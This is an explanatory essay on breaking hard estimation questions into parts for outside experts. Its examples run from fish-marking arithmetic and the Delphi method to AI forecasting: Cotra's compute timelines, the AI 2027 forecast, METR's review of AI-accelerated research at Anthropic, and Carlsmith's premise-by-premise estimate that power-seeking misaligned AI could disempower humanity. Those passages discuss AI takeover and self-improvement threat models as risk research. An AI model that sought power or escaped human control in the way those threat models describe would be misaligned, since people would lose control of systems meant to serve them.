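Parts of the chip question could also go to people in distant fields. Suppose prosecutors have described 40 smuggled shipments, journalists have described 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Biologists solve a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count how many are marked. The same arithmetic gives an estimate of 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100 shipments in total, and a biologist could work that out without hearing about chips.

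However, the method assumes that the two catches are independent, and journalists can learn of shipments from indictments. If six of the 12 shared shipments reached the newspapers only because of the indictments, the journalists found 24 on their own, and prosecutors also knew about six of those. The estimate then rises to 40 × 24 ÷ 6 = 160. The biologist could not correct the estimate unless somebody who knew how the lists were made told them about the indictments.

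### Seven experts who never met

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, hid a different piece of information from its experts, namely who held which opinion. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes a series of detailed questionnaires, with selected feedback between rounds on what the others thought. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Four were economists, and the others were a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in how well structures withstand attack. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final answers from 167 to 360.

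Like sequential unmasking, the method records each person's own answer before anything can influence it. According to *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), later versions also asked subsidiary questions and invited people whose estimates fell outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them. This could bring out a fact that only one person knew, but it could also pressure someone who was right into changing their answer.

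Nobody could check the bomb estimate, so the narrower range shows agreement, not accuracy. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that answers tended to improve over the rounds on questions where the researchers could check them. But *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique that RAND itself published, called the conventional Delphi method "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated".

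### Nine problems in three months

A well-known story against withholding the purpose of a task comes from the physicist Richard Feynman. During the Second World War, he took over a group at Los Alamos that used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy an atomic bomb would release. Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that the Army had picked the operators for their engineering ability and then told them nothing. They punched numbers they didn't understand and finished three problems in nine months.

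Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission from the security officers for Feynman to explain the work. The group then solved nine problems in three months. The operators worked nights without supervision and invented better procedures, including one for correcting mistakes. A wrong number at first affected only the numbers near it, so they could recalculate a small deck of cards around the error while the full deck kept running, then swap in the corrected cards.

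Feynman gave this account in a 1975 talk, some thirty years later, and the lecture wasn't the only change. He said the previous leader had stopped supervising anyone because he was absorbed in making a machine print tables of arctangents. The group also learned to run two or three problems at once. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the mathematician Naomi Livesay with programming the machines and leading their operators, but Feynman doesn't mention her in his account of the group. The lecture therefore did not produce the ninefold improvement alone, though it may well have helped. The operators also learned from it that they were helping to win a war, so some of the gain may have come from enthusiasm.

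His story about the uranium plant at Oak Ridge is better evidence because the missing fact was specific. The Army kept bomb physics at Los Alamos, and most of the plant's workers didn't know what the uranium was for. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited and saw them moving a large container of uranium solution. They planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and was sure the plant would never hold that much. It didn't know that far less is dangerous in water, which slows neutrons and makes them more effective.

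Officers wanted Feynman to give the plant a list of safety rules without the reasons. He refused, arguing that people couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them, and a colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The engineers then did their own calculations and redesigned the plant. People writing rules at Los Alamos couldn't have covered every pipe and valve in a building they hadn't seen.

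### Hints and specifications

Feynman's operators learned what their numbers meant, whereas Dror's examiners learned what the answer was supposed to be. The contest organisers likewise told people exactly how they would judge a solution, but not which solution they expected. The people who misjudged a film review from a few quoted words lacked useful context, because the surrounding text would have shown them what the words meant.

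So a coordinator should withhold context that points towards a particular answer and share context that explains what would make an answer useful. No experiment described here compared these two kinds of context directly, so this is an inference from rather different cases.

The same fact can help an answerer and also bias them. Once Feynman's operators knew that a higher pressure meant a bigger explosion, they could interpret the results, but they also knew which result everybody was hoping for. That probably did little harm, because the machines did the arithmetic. An examiner looking at a smudge has far more room to see what they expect. A coordinator can therefore explain the purpose quite freely to somebody adding up customs records, but should be more careful with somebody judging whether a Chinese official's speech is a threat.

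An analyst estimating Huawei's output needs to know that the coordinator wants computing power rather than the number of chips, and wants chips that rely on stockpiled foreign memory counted separately. The analyst doesn't need to know that the minister favours the controls. Once the analyst has written down an estimate, the coordinator can explain the decision and ask whether a different figure would have been more useful. The analyst might then point out that chips stored in a warehouse don't speed up research.

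## What happened when AI strategy questions were handed out in parts?

Researchers have been splitting questions about AI and handing out the parts since at least 2013. Specialists mostly answered their parts well. The bigger errors tended to be in parts that nobody studied closely, or in how the coordinator combined the answers.

### How fast could AI improve itself?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to make this argument researchable in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by asking what return an AI system would get from using its abilities to improve itself.

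Suppose a 10% improvement to an AI system lets it find another improvement k times as large, which lets it find a third, and so on. If k is 0.5, the gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to 20%. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The value of k is unknown, so Yudkowsky suggested collecting indirect evidence, such as the growth of the human brain during evolution and the way chess programs improved on faster computers.

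One part of this that is easy to separate is how fast algorithms improve when the hardware stays the same. MIRI gave that part to Katja Grace, a visiting researcher, and wrote in *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* that it wanted the data to inform Yudkowsky's question. The six domains were SAT problems (a type of logic puzzle), chess and Go, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, mixed integer programming (a type of planning problem), and some forms of machine learning.

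In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware. So if faster chips made a program 100 times as fast over some period, better algorithms typically made it another 10 to 100 times as fast. Most algorithmic improvements were small, and together they produced fairly smooth progress over the years.

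That was a useful answer to Grace's question, and people still cite it. But k depends on how much extra progress comes from extra effort, which can't be worked out from the rate of progress alone. If algorithms improve at a steady rate while the number of researchers stays the same, the returns to effort look good. If they improve at the same rate while the number of researchers doubles every few years, each researcher is achieving less and less, and an explosion looks much less likely.

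The choice of domains also matters. AI Impacts, a research project that Grace went on to lead, notes that mixed integer programming drew attention because its performance had improved so much. Other optimization problems improved less consistently. Machine learning, which turned out to matter most, looked weak in the data because its gains in percentage accuracy diminished steeply. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so progress looks slower as a program approaches that limit. By 2017, AI Impacts was warning that progress in machine learning had sped up since Grace's report.

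Thirteen years later, researchers are still arguing about how to measure the same part. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some new algorithms help very little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. Someone who measures them only at large scale will credit the algorithm with a gain that partly came from the extra computing power. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure often enough to keep this error small, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

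### When will transformative AI arrive?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded much of the early work on AI risk, set out to forecast when someone could build AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra asked how much computing power it would take to train such a system, and when somebody could afford it.

One input was the computing power of the human brain. Joe Carlsmith, then a colleague of Cotra's, wrote a long report on that alone. He talked to neuroscientists and other experts, who could explain how signals pass between brain cells without knowing about AI forecasts. One of his estimates starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between cells. Each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying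 the low figures gives 10¹³ operations per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷.

The experts disagreed on many points. Carlsmith compared this estimate with others based on different methods and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second, about what one H100 chip can do, was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software.

Cotra combined six hypotheses about how much computation training would take. One was that it would take as much as a brain performs between birth and adulthood, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for about a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ operations. Another was that it would take as much as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed, about 10⁴¹. The other four fell in between. The forecast can be written as

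P(affordable by year t) = Σ wᵢ × P(Fᵢ(t) ≤ S(t) × H(t))

Here wᵢ is the weight on hypothesis i, S(t) is the most that anyone will spend on a training run in year t, in dollars, and H(t) is the number of operations a dollar buys. The term Fᵢ(t) is the number of operations needed, which shrinks as algorithms improve:

Fᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(2020) ÷ 2^((t − 2020)/h)

Here, h is the number of years better algorithms take to halve the computation needed. Cotra also capped the total improvement and left 10% of the weight for the possibility that none of the six hypotheses would be enough. The median was around 2050.

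The top of Carlsmith's range for the brain was 10,000 times the bottom, so it makes sense that Cotra wanted experts on it. But of the model's four main components, Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She set h, the halving time, at two to three years. In the best-known measurement at the time, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computation needed to classify images to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra deliberately chose a slower rate, partly because researchers find it easier to tune algorithms for tasks that already take little computation to run.

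Later estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, put many benchmarks on a single scale and found that the training computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. An earlier paper by Ho and others had found a threefold yearly fall for the first stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure at 16 to 60, looking only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation.

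| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | A future transformative system | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classification, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and others, 2024 | First stage of training, 2012–2023 | 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 6 times |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

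If h is 2.5 years, better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 5 between 2020 and 2026. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the factor is about 47,000. The second factor is almost 9,000 times the first, a gap nearly as large as the whole range that Carlsmith's neuroscience left open. After six years, the part that got the long report and the expert interviews was therefore no more important than the part that got the least attention.

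The comparison isn't entirely fair to Cotra. The later figures are about matching a level that some AI system had already reached, which is easier than getting there first. Cotra needed to know how fast the requirements would fall for a system that nobody had built. Still, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, so he has seen data that Cotra couldn't have.

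Kaplan also disclosed that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. So a shortage of chips probably wouldn't stop China from training a model that large. A run of that size takes roughly 30,000 H100s about three months if the chips work at 40% of their peak speed, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents this year. A shortage could still slow the experiments that produce better algorithms, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

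In 2021 Yudkowsky objected to the way Cotra had divided the problem. In his view, an AI system would use computation so differently from a brain that the brain's total computation is a poor guide to how much the system needs, just as the brain's 20 watts are a poor guide to how much electricity an AI system will use. On this view, the neuroscientists' answer could be right and still not help. None of them could have raised the objection, because they had only been asked about brains.

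Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts of AI's software engineering skills already looked much too conservative. By then she was no longer relying on the 2020 model.

### A list sorted by who should answer

Open Philanthropy also paid other people to split the subject further. In December 2023 Nuño Sempere and co-authors published *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that ranks each question by importance, from one star to three. They gave most of the three-star questions a label for the kind of answerer they suit:

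| Label | Suits | Example from the list |
|---|---|---|
| FE | Someone making a quick estimate from rough numbers | What fraction of labour will AI automate by 2028? |
| RP | A think tank or research fellow | By what year will AI generate at least 15% of patented designs? |
| FT | A forecasting tournament | How many operations will the largest training run use? |
| UF | A forecasting group, though nobody may be able to check the answer | How much extinction risk comes from the first run ten times the size of GPT-4's? |
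| DG | An organisation that gathers data | The patents question again |

The authors gave some questions two labels. For example, they marked total Chinese government spending on training AI models as both RP and UF, since China's mixed economy makes the spending hard to define and Beijing probably won't publish it. They call the boundary between FT and UF "fairly arbitrary". For questions that have no public record to check, they suggest a "resolution council", a panel that would settle the answer by its best judgment.

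The labels give each answerer a job of a suitable size, which solves a problem that Relay's players had, but they don't help anyone put the answers back together. The clearest case is Cotra's forecast, which the list breaks into 14 questions, one for each of its parameters. An economist could estimate how much of GDP a country would spend on computing, and an engineer could forecast the number of operations per dollar. But one of the 14 questions is how much weight to give each of the six hypotheses. Someone who hasn't studied the whole forecast can't answer that, and an outsider who tried would in effect be doing part of the coordinator's job.

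Twelve of the 14 questions got one star. The other two got two stars each and are about how likely it is that training a transformative system would take more computation than any of the hypotheses suggests. Both concern whether the split is wrong, so it makes sense to rank them higher.

The questions about GPT-4's successors raise another difficulty. To estimate the risk from a model ten times larger, a forecaster has to assume how much safety work and regulation there will be by then. One suggestion in the list is to tell forecasters to assume a typical scenario, with the caveat that each would imagine a different one. The alternative is to average over every scenario, which is better defined but harder to think about. Forecasters asked about smuggling over the next five years face the same choice about how strict the controls will be.

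The stars were a mixed guide to what would happen soon. The list gives one star to the question of when an AI system would first reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind's systems reached that standard in July 2024, seven months after the list came out.

### How likely is catastrophe from power-seeking AI?

After the brain report, Carlsmith examined whether AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) considers systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand their own strategic situation. It divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true.

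| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This scales up until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
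| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the probabilities is about 5%. Unlike the two panels estimating home production and smuggling, Carlsmith could multiply his probabilities without assuming independence, because each is conditional on the earlier ones. But this means the premises are not self-contained, and most of what a person needs to know to answer the fifth is in the first four. That person has to imagine a world in which companies have widely deployed misaligned systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then judge whether people in that world would get the systems under control.

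Carlsmith estimated the probabilities himself, then sought other people's estimates. Reviewers of the report gave overall probabilities ranging from less than one in a million (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares, who runs MIRI). Soares thought that multiplying his own answers still understated the danger, and others have also objected to long chains of premises for this reason. Later, 21 superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment assessed the premises, and their combined estimate was about 1%.

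Splitting the question made it easier to find where people disagreed, since a reviewer who rejects the conclusion has to reject some premise. But the table can't settle the disagreement. Few of the premises can be checked before it is too late to act on the answer, and much of the argument relies on the third, which depends on what counts as "much harder".

The total is also very sensitive to small changes in the premises. Raising the probability of every premise by ten percentage points, and the last to 100%, gives almost 13%. Lowering them all by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people can tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance of something that has never happened, so a reader might reasonably defend any total between these. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small changes to each premise would be enough to double the total in this way, and someone who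 sees only the new total can't tell which premises changed.

The six premises leave out other ways things could go wrong, such as a government using obedient AI systems to take permanent control. Carlsmith meant to cover only one kind of risk, so people mislabel his figure when they quote it as the risk from AI in general.

### The timelines behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. The question was again how soon AI would speed up its own development. To make it easier to answer, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast one milestone, a "superhuman coder", meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineers at a leading AI company can do, much faster and cheaply enough to run in large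 numbers.

They split this forecast in two ways. One used measurements from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The questions were how long the horizon is now, how long it would need to be, and how quickly it doubles. The other asked when AI systems would master a particular set of research engineering tasks, and then how long it would take to close each of several gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases. Lifland and Jurkovic answered the questions themselves, as did forecasters at FutureSearch, whose answers pointed to later dates.

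In June 2025 a long critique on the forum LessWrong showed that one of these questions made almost no difference. A main version of the first model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes five months. After n doublings, the time elapsed is

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never reaches 50 months, however large n is. Twenty doublings take about 44 months and forty take about 49. Twenty extra doublings multiply the horizon by about a million, so an error of that size in the present horizon would shift the date by only about five months. If every doubling took five months, the same error would shift it by more than eight years.

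With this curve, weeks of careful work by an outsider to measure the current time horizon would have made almost no difference to the result. The result depended almost entirely on whether doublings speed up and by how much, and there was little data on that. The critique also found that the model's curve fitted past measurements badly, and that the second model's published code didn't use a curve that the write-up described fitting to the data. Nobody who had answered only one of the questions would have seen either problem, because both were in how the answers were combined.

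Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, though they defended the idea that doublings would speed up. In December 2025 the group replaced the model with a new one that forecast full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

That component then moved in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that progress inside Anthropic is now several months ahead of the original scenario. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) The critics were right about the model, but its date may still prove more accurate than the date from the better model that replaced it. A badly built forecast can be roughly right by luck, and whether this one is roughly right will depend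 on what happens in 2027.

### Asking METR how fast Anthropic is going

Mowshowitz's judgment is based on the most direct attempt so far, by METR, to answer Yudkowsky's question. METR asked how much faster Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks than before, and how much of the change was due to AI. It did not try to say whether AI would start an intelligence explosion.

The people who answered had far better access than Grace or Cotra. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed the company's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens. METR's staff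 didn't work for Anthropic, but they knew what the question was for.

METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

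The factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already reached the threshold.

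Anthropic had told the public in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. "Less than two" was accurate, but it turned an estimate into a yes-or-no answer at the one point where the difference mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.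 On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave readers its conclusions without most of the reasons. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. The withheld material includes METR's grounds for thinking that AI is behind most of the speed-up, and its analysis of what might slow progress down. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't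 discuss.

This goes against the hidden-profile experiments, which suggest passing on the facts as well as the conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together, so another reader might have reached a different conclusion.

METR's access did let it check a type of evidence that outsiders usually have to take on trust. Anthropic had earlier supported a risk report with a survey of its staff's use of AI models. In a May review, METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse and badly framed. METR's own research had also found that people give badly calibrated answers to such surveys.

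Outsiders have still tried to build on the twofold figure. Cotra reasons that a company's overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power hasn't grown faster than before, the effective amount of work must have risen by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's guess for today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

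Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about computing power. A company whose researchers suddenly work much faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments, since otherwise their ideas would have to wait to be tested. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. In Cotra's simple model, if algorithms are improving three times as fast and computing power for experiments is also three times its old trend, researchers' work needs to have risen only threefold instead of ninefold.

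The two readings have different consequences for the chip controls. If AI labour explains most of the speed-up, a rival with a good coding model could get much of the same benefit with modest hardware, though it would still need chips to run the model. If computing power for experiments explains a large part, a shortage of chips would set the rival back more than one would expect from the size of a single training run. Tadepalli similarly thinks the result favours rules that limit the computing power companies use for research.

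Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its computing power for research has grown. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes to report how it allocates its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. It also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access comparable to its internal risk teams'.

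## How do errors from splitting show up, and how can they be caught?

Outside critics could find flaws in Cotra's forecast and in the *AI 2027* timelines because both models were public. A minister's staff who send five subquestions to five contractors usually have no outside critics, so they need their own ways to catch mistakes.

Psychologists have studied a simple version of the problem since the 1970s. They ask people to estimate, either directly or in parts, a number that the researchers can look up, and then compare which method gets closer.

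### When parts beat the whole

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated parts of the answer, such as the population, the percentage of people who smoked and how much each smoker used, and the researchers did the arithmetic. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers calculated from parts.

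Splitting helped most when the students knew least. It made almost no difference to their estimates of the number of American families, which were good either way. The hardest question was about a contest in which Philadelphia's high schools sent in handwritten postcards advertising chewing gum. In one set of classes, the typical direct answer was off by a factor of 831 and the typical answer worked out in parts was off by a factor of 148, which was still too inaccurate to use.

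MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, later ran a tougher test with 280 people and ten questions. These are some of the results, as the average factor by which people were wrong (1 would be perfect):

| Quantity | True value | Asked whole | Asked in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
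| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 17 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved estimates of five of the six very large numbers but worsened estimates of three of the four small ones. It failed badly on Argentine immigrants because people disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, so multiplying the parts compounded their mistakes.

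MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommended splitting only when people are very unsure of a quantity, expect it to have at least seven digits, and find the parts easier to estimate than the whole. The digit rule is less useful than the condition about easier parts because, as they admitted, it depends on the units. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips has six digits, but the same chips' computing power in operations per second has more than twenty.

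Errors in the same direction are also dangerous because they compound when the parts are multiplied. An analyst who overrates Chinese industry may overestimate the number of factories, the output of each factory and the share of chips that work. If each estimate is 20% too high, the total is 73% too high. MacGregor's *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), a review of this research, also warns of this and recommends splitting mainly for highly uncertain quantities.

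The results are less encouraging when people have to say how uncertain they are. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for a range of values for each quantity, including a high value that the truth had only a 1% chance of exceeding and a low value that it had only a 1% chance of falling below. Splitting didn't significantly improve the middle estimates or the ranges, but it changed the direction of the mistakes. People who answered directly tended to guess too low, with the truth often above their high value, while people who split the question tended to guess too high, with the truth often below their low value.

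According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the people in that experiment said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. So even if outsiders find their subquestions easy, a coordinator can't conclude that the split has worked.

Some evidence favours splitting. In the experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. Some students judged how likely an answer was if a related fact was true and if it was false, and a formula combined their judgments. The combined judgments were more accurate than direct judgments of the answer, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire.

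Very little of this research is about the kind of question a minister asks, as the forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* points out. The post quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who wrote that many proposals for splitting forecasts rested on "an act of faith". It suggests an experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts of yes-or-no events between them, splitting some and not others. At 20 minutes per forecast, this would take less than six hours each. A commenter noted that people who split a question also tend to think about it for longer, which could explain some of the gains in earlier studies. Fixing the time per forecast would help rule that out.

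### Parts that nobody listed

People who receive a list tend to treat it as complete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Their diagram listed reasons a car might not start. Some people saw the full diagram, and others saw a version with several main branches missing.

The people with the shorter diagram should have given much more weight to "all other problems", but they gave it barely any more. In one comparison, they gave about 22% to everything other than the battery, the fuel system and the engine, while people who saw those other causes listed gave them about 44% in total. Professional mechanics made the same mistake.

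Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations, which are roughly that the missing causes don't come to mind (availability), that people are unsure what "all other" covers (ambiguity), and that people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). The last would be a particular problem for a coordinator in government, since a list from a minister's office looks official.

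Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained the pattern more generally. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Listing the specific ways something could happen raises its judged probability, and listing the ways its alternative could happen lowers it. When people separately judge three or more possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, their probabilities usually add up to more than 100%. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found that physicians tend to give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has listed.

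A coordinator could ask how likely the rival is to get round the chip controls, or ask separately about smuggling through Malaysia, smuggling through Singapore, renting chips abroad and buying through an American affiliate. The theory predicts that asking separately will make evasion look more likely, even if nobody favours a particular answer. Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies, so it may help to ask how many of twenty past embargoes the target got round.

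### Multiplying cautious numbers

Listing requirements has the opposite effect, because each one lowers the overall probability. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall (0.5⁶). By late March 2016 Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four of the stages. His chance was now 25% by Silver's figures (0.5 × 0.5), but his chance on prediction markets was about 75%.

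Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy and blamed it partly on people forgetting that the probability of each later stage should assume the earlier stages have already happened. A candidate who had won four contests was probably stronger than the one Silver had imagined in August. Even people who know to adjust for this tend to adjust too little, because it is hard to imagine being that surprised.

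People also list stages that aren't necessary. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, another version of the argument, points out that Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which never happened because Trump already had enough delegates.

The third mistake is to avoid extreme numbers. The market's 75% estimate implied probabilities of roughly 90% and 80% for the last two stages, which many careful people would have thought overconfident. Anyone who prefers moderate numbers can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

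One election can't show that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence, because Silver's reasoning still gave a low number after the surprise had happened.

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI has an appendix meant to guard against the problems of long arguments, but Nate Soares still suspected that the report's 5% estimate came largely from the number of steps. He argued that people trying to look reasonably uncertain about each step will choose numbers near 50%, which multiply to about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate falls between those figures.

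Soares's quick estimates were 77% for a version with three premises and about 69% for the one with six, and he took the gap as a sign that he hadn't fully allowed for this effect himself.

The appendix also included a version phrased in terms of things going well. Soares thought this didn't help, because a single failed premise was still enough for survival. He suggested also listing the conditions for humanity's survival and multiplying their probabilities. With invented figures of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. This and the 5% estimate for catastrophe add up to 27.5% instead of 100%, so at least one of them would have to be too low.

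Carlsmith replied that some outcomes, such as being struck by lightning soon after winning the lottery, do need several separate things to happen. The skill is in dividing an argument where its parts are separate. If one factor affects several premises, it should become a premise itself. Carlsmith thought any version of the case for catastrophe needed at least two or three steps, because AI has to arrive, aligning it has to be hard, and people have to fail. He also doubted that survival would need everything on a list like Soares's.

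He accepted part of the criticism, though, and was already thinking of raising one probability. If AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, we probably live in a world where people are more likely to lose control of them completely.

Other people have defended the method. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman answered that his probabilities already assumed the earlier steps had gone well. He said he had left out alternative routes on purpose because he thought one route was far more likely than the rest, and he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project said its best forecasters had used the method all the time.

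Another commenter pointed out how difficult Kaufman's task was. By Kaufman's figures, the freezing and storage had only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large industry, that would also make the later steps more likely. Few people could adjust about thirty probabilities in this way.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier steps into account. But people find such probabilities hard to judge, and the task is harder for outsiders than for Carlsmith or Kaufman, because outsiders don't know the earlier steps unless the coordinator describes them.

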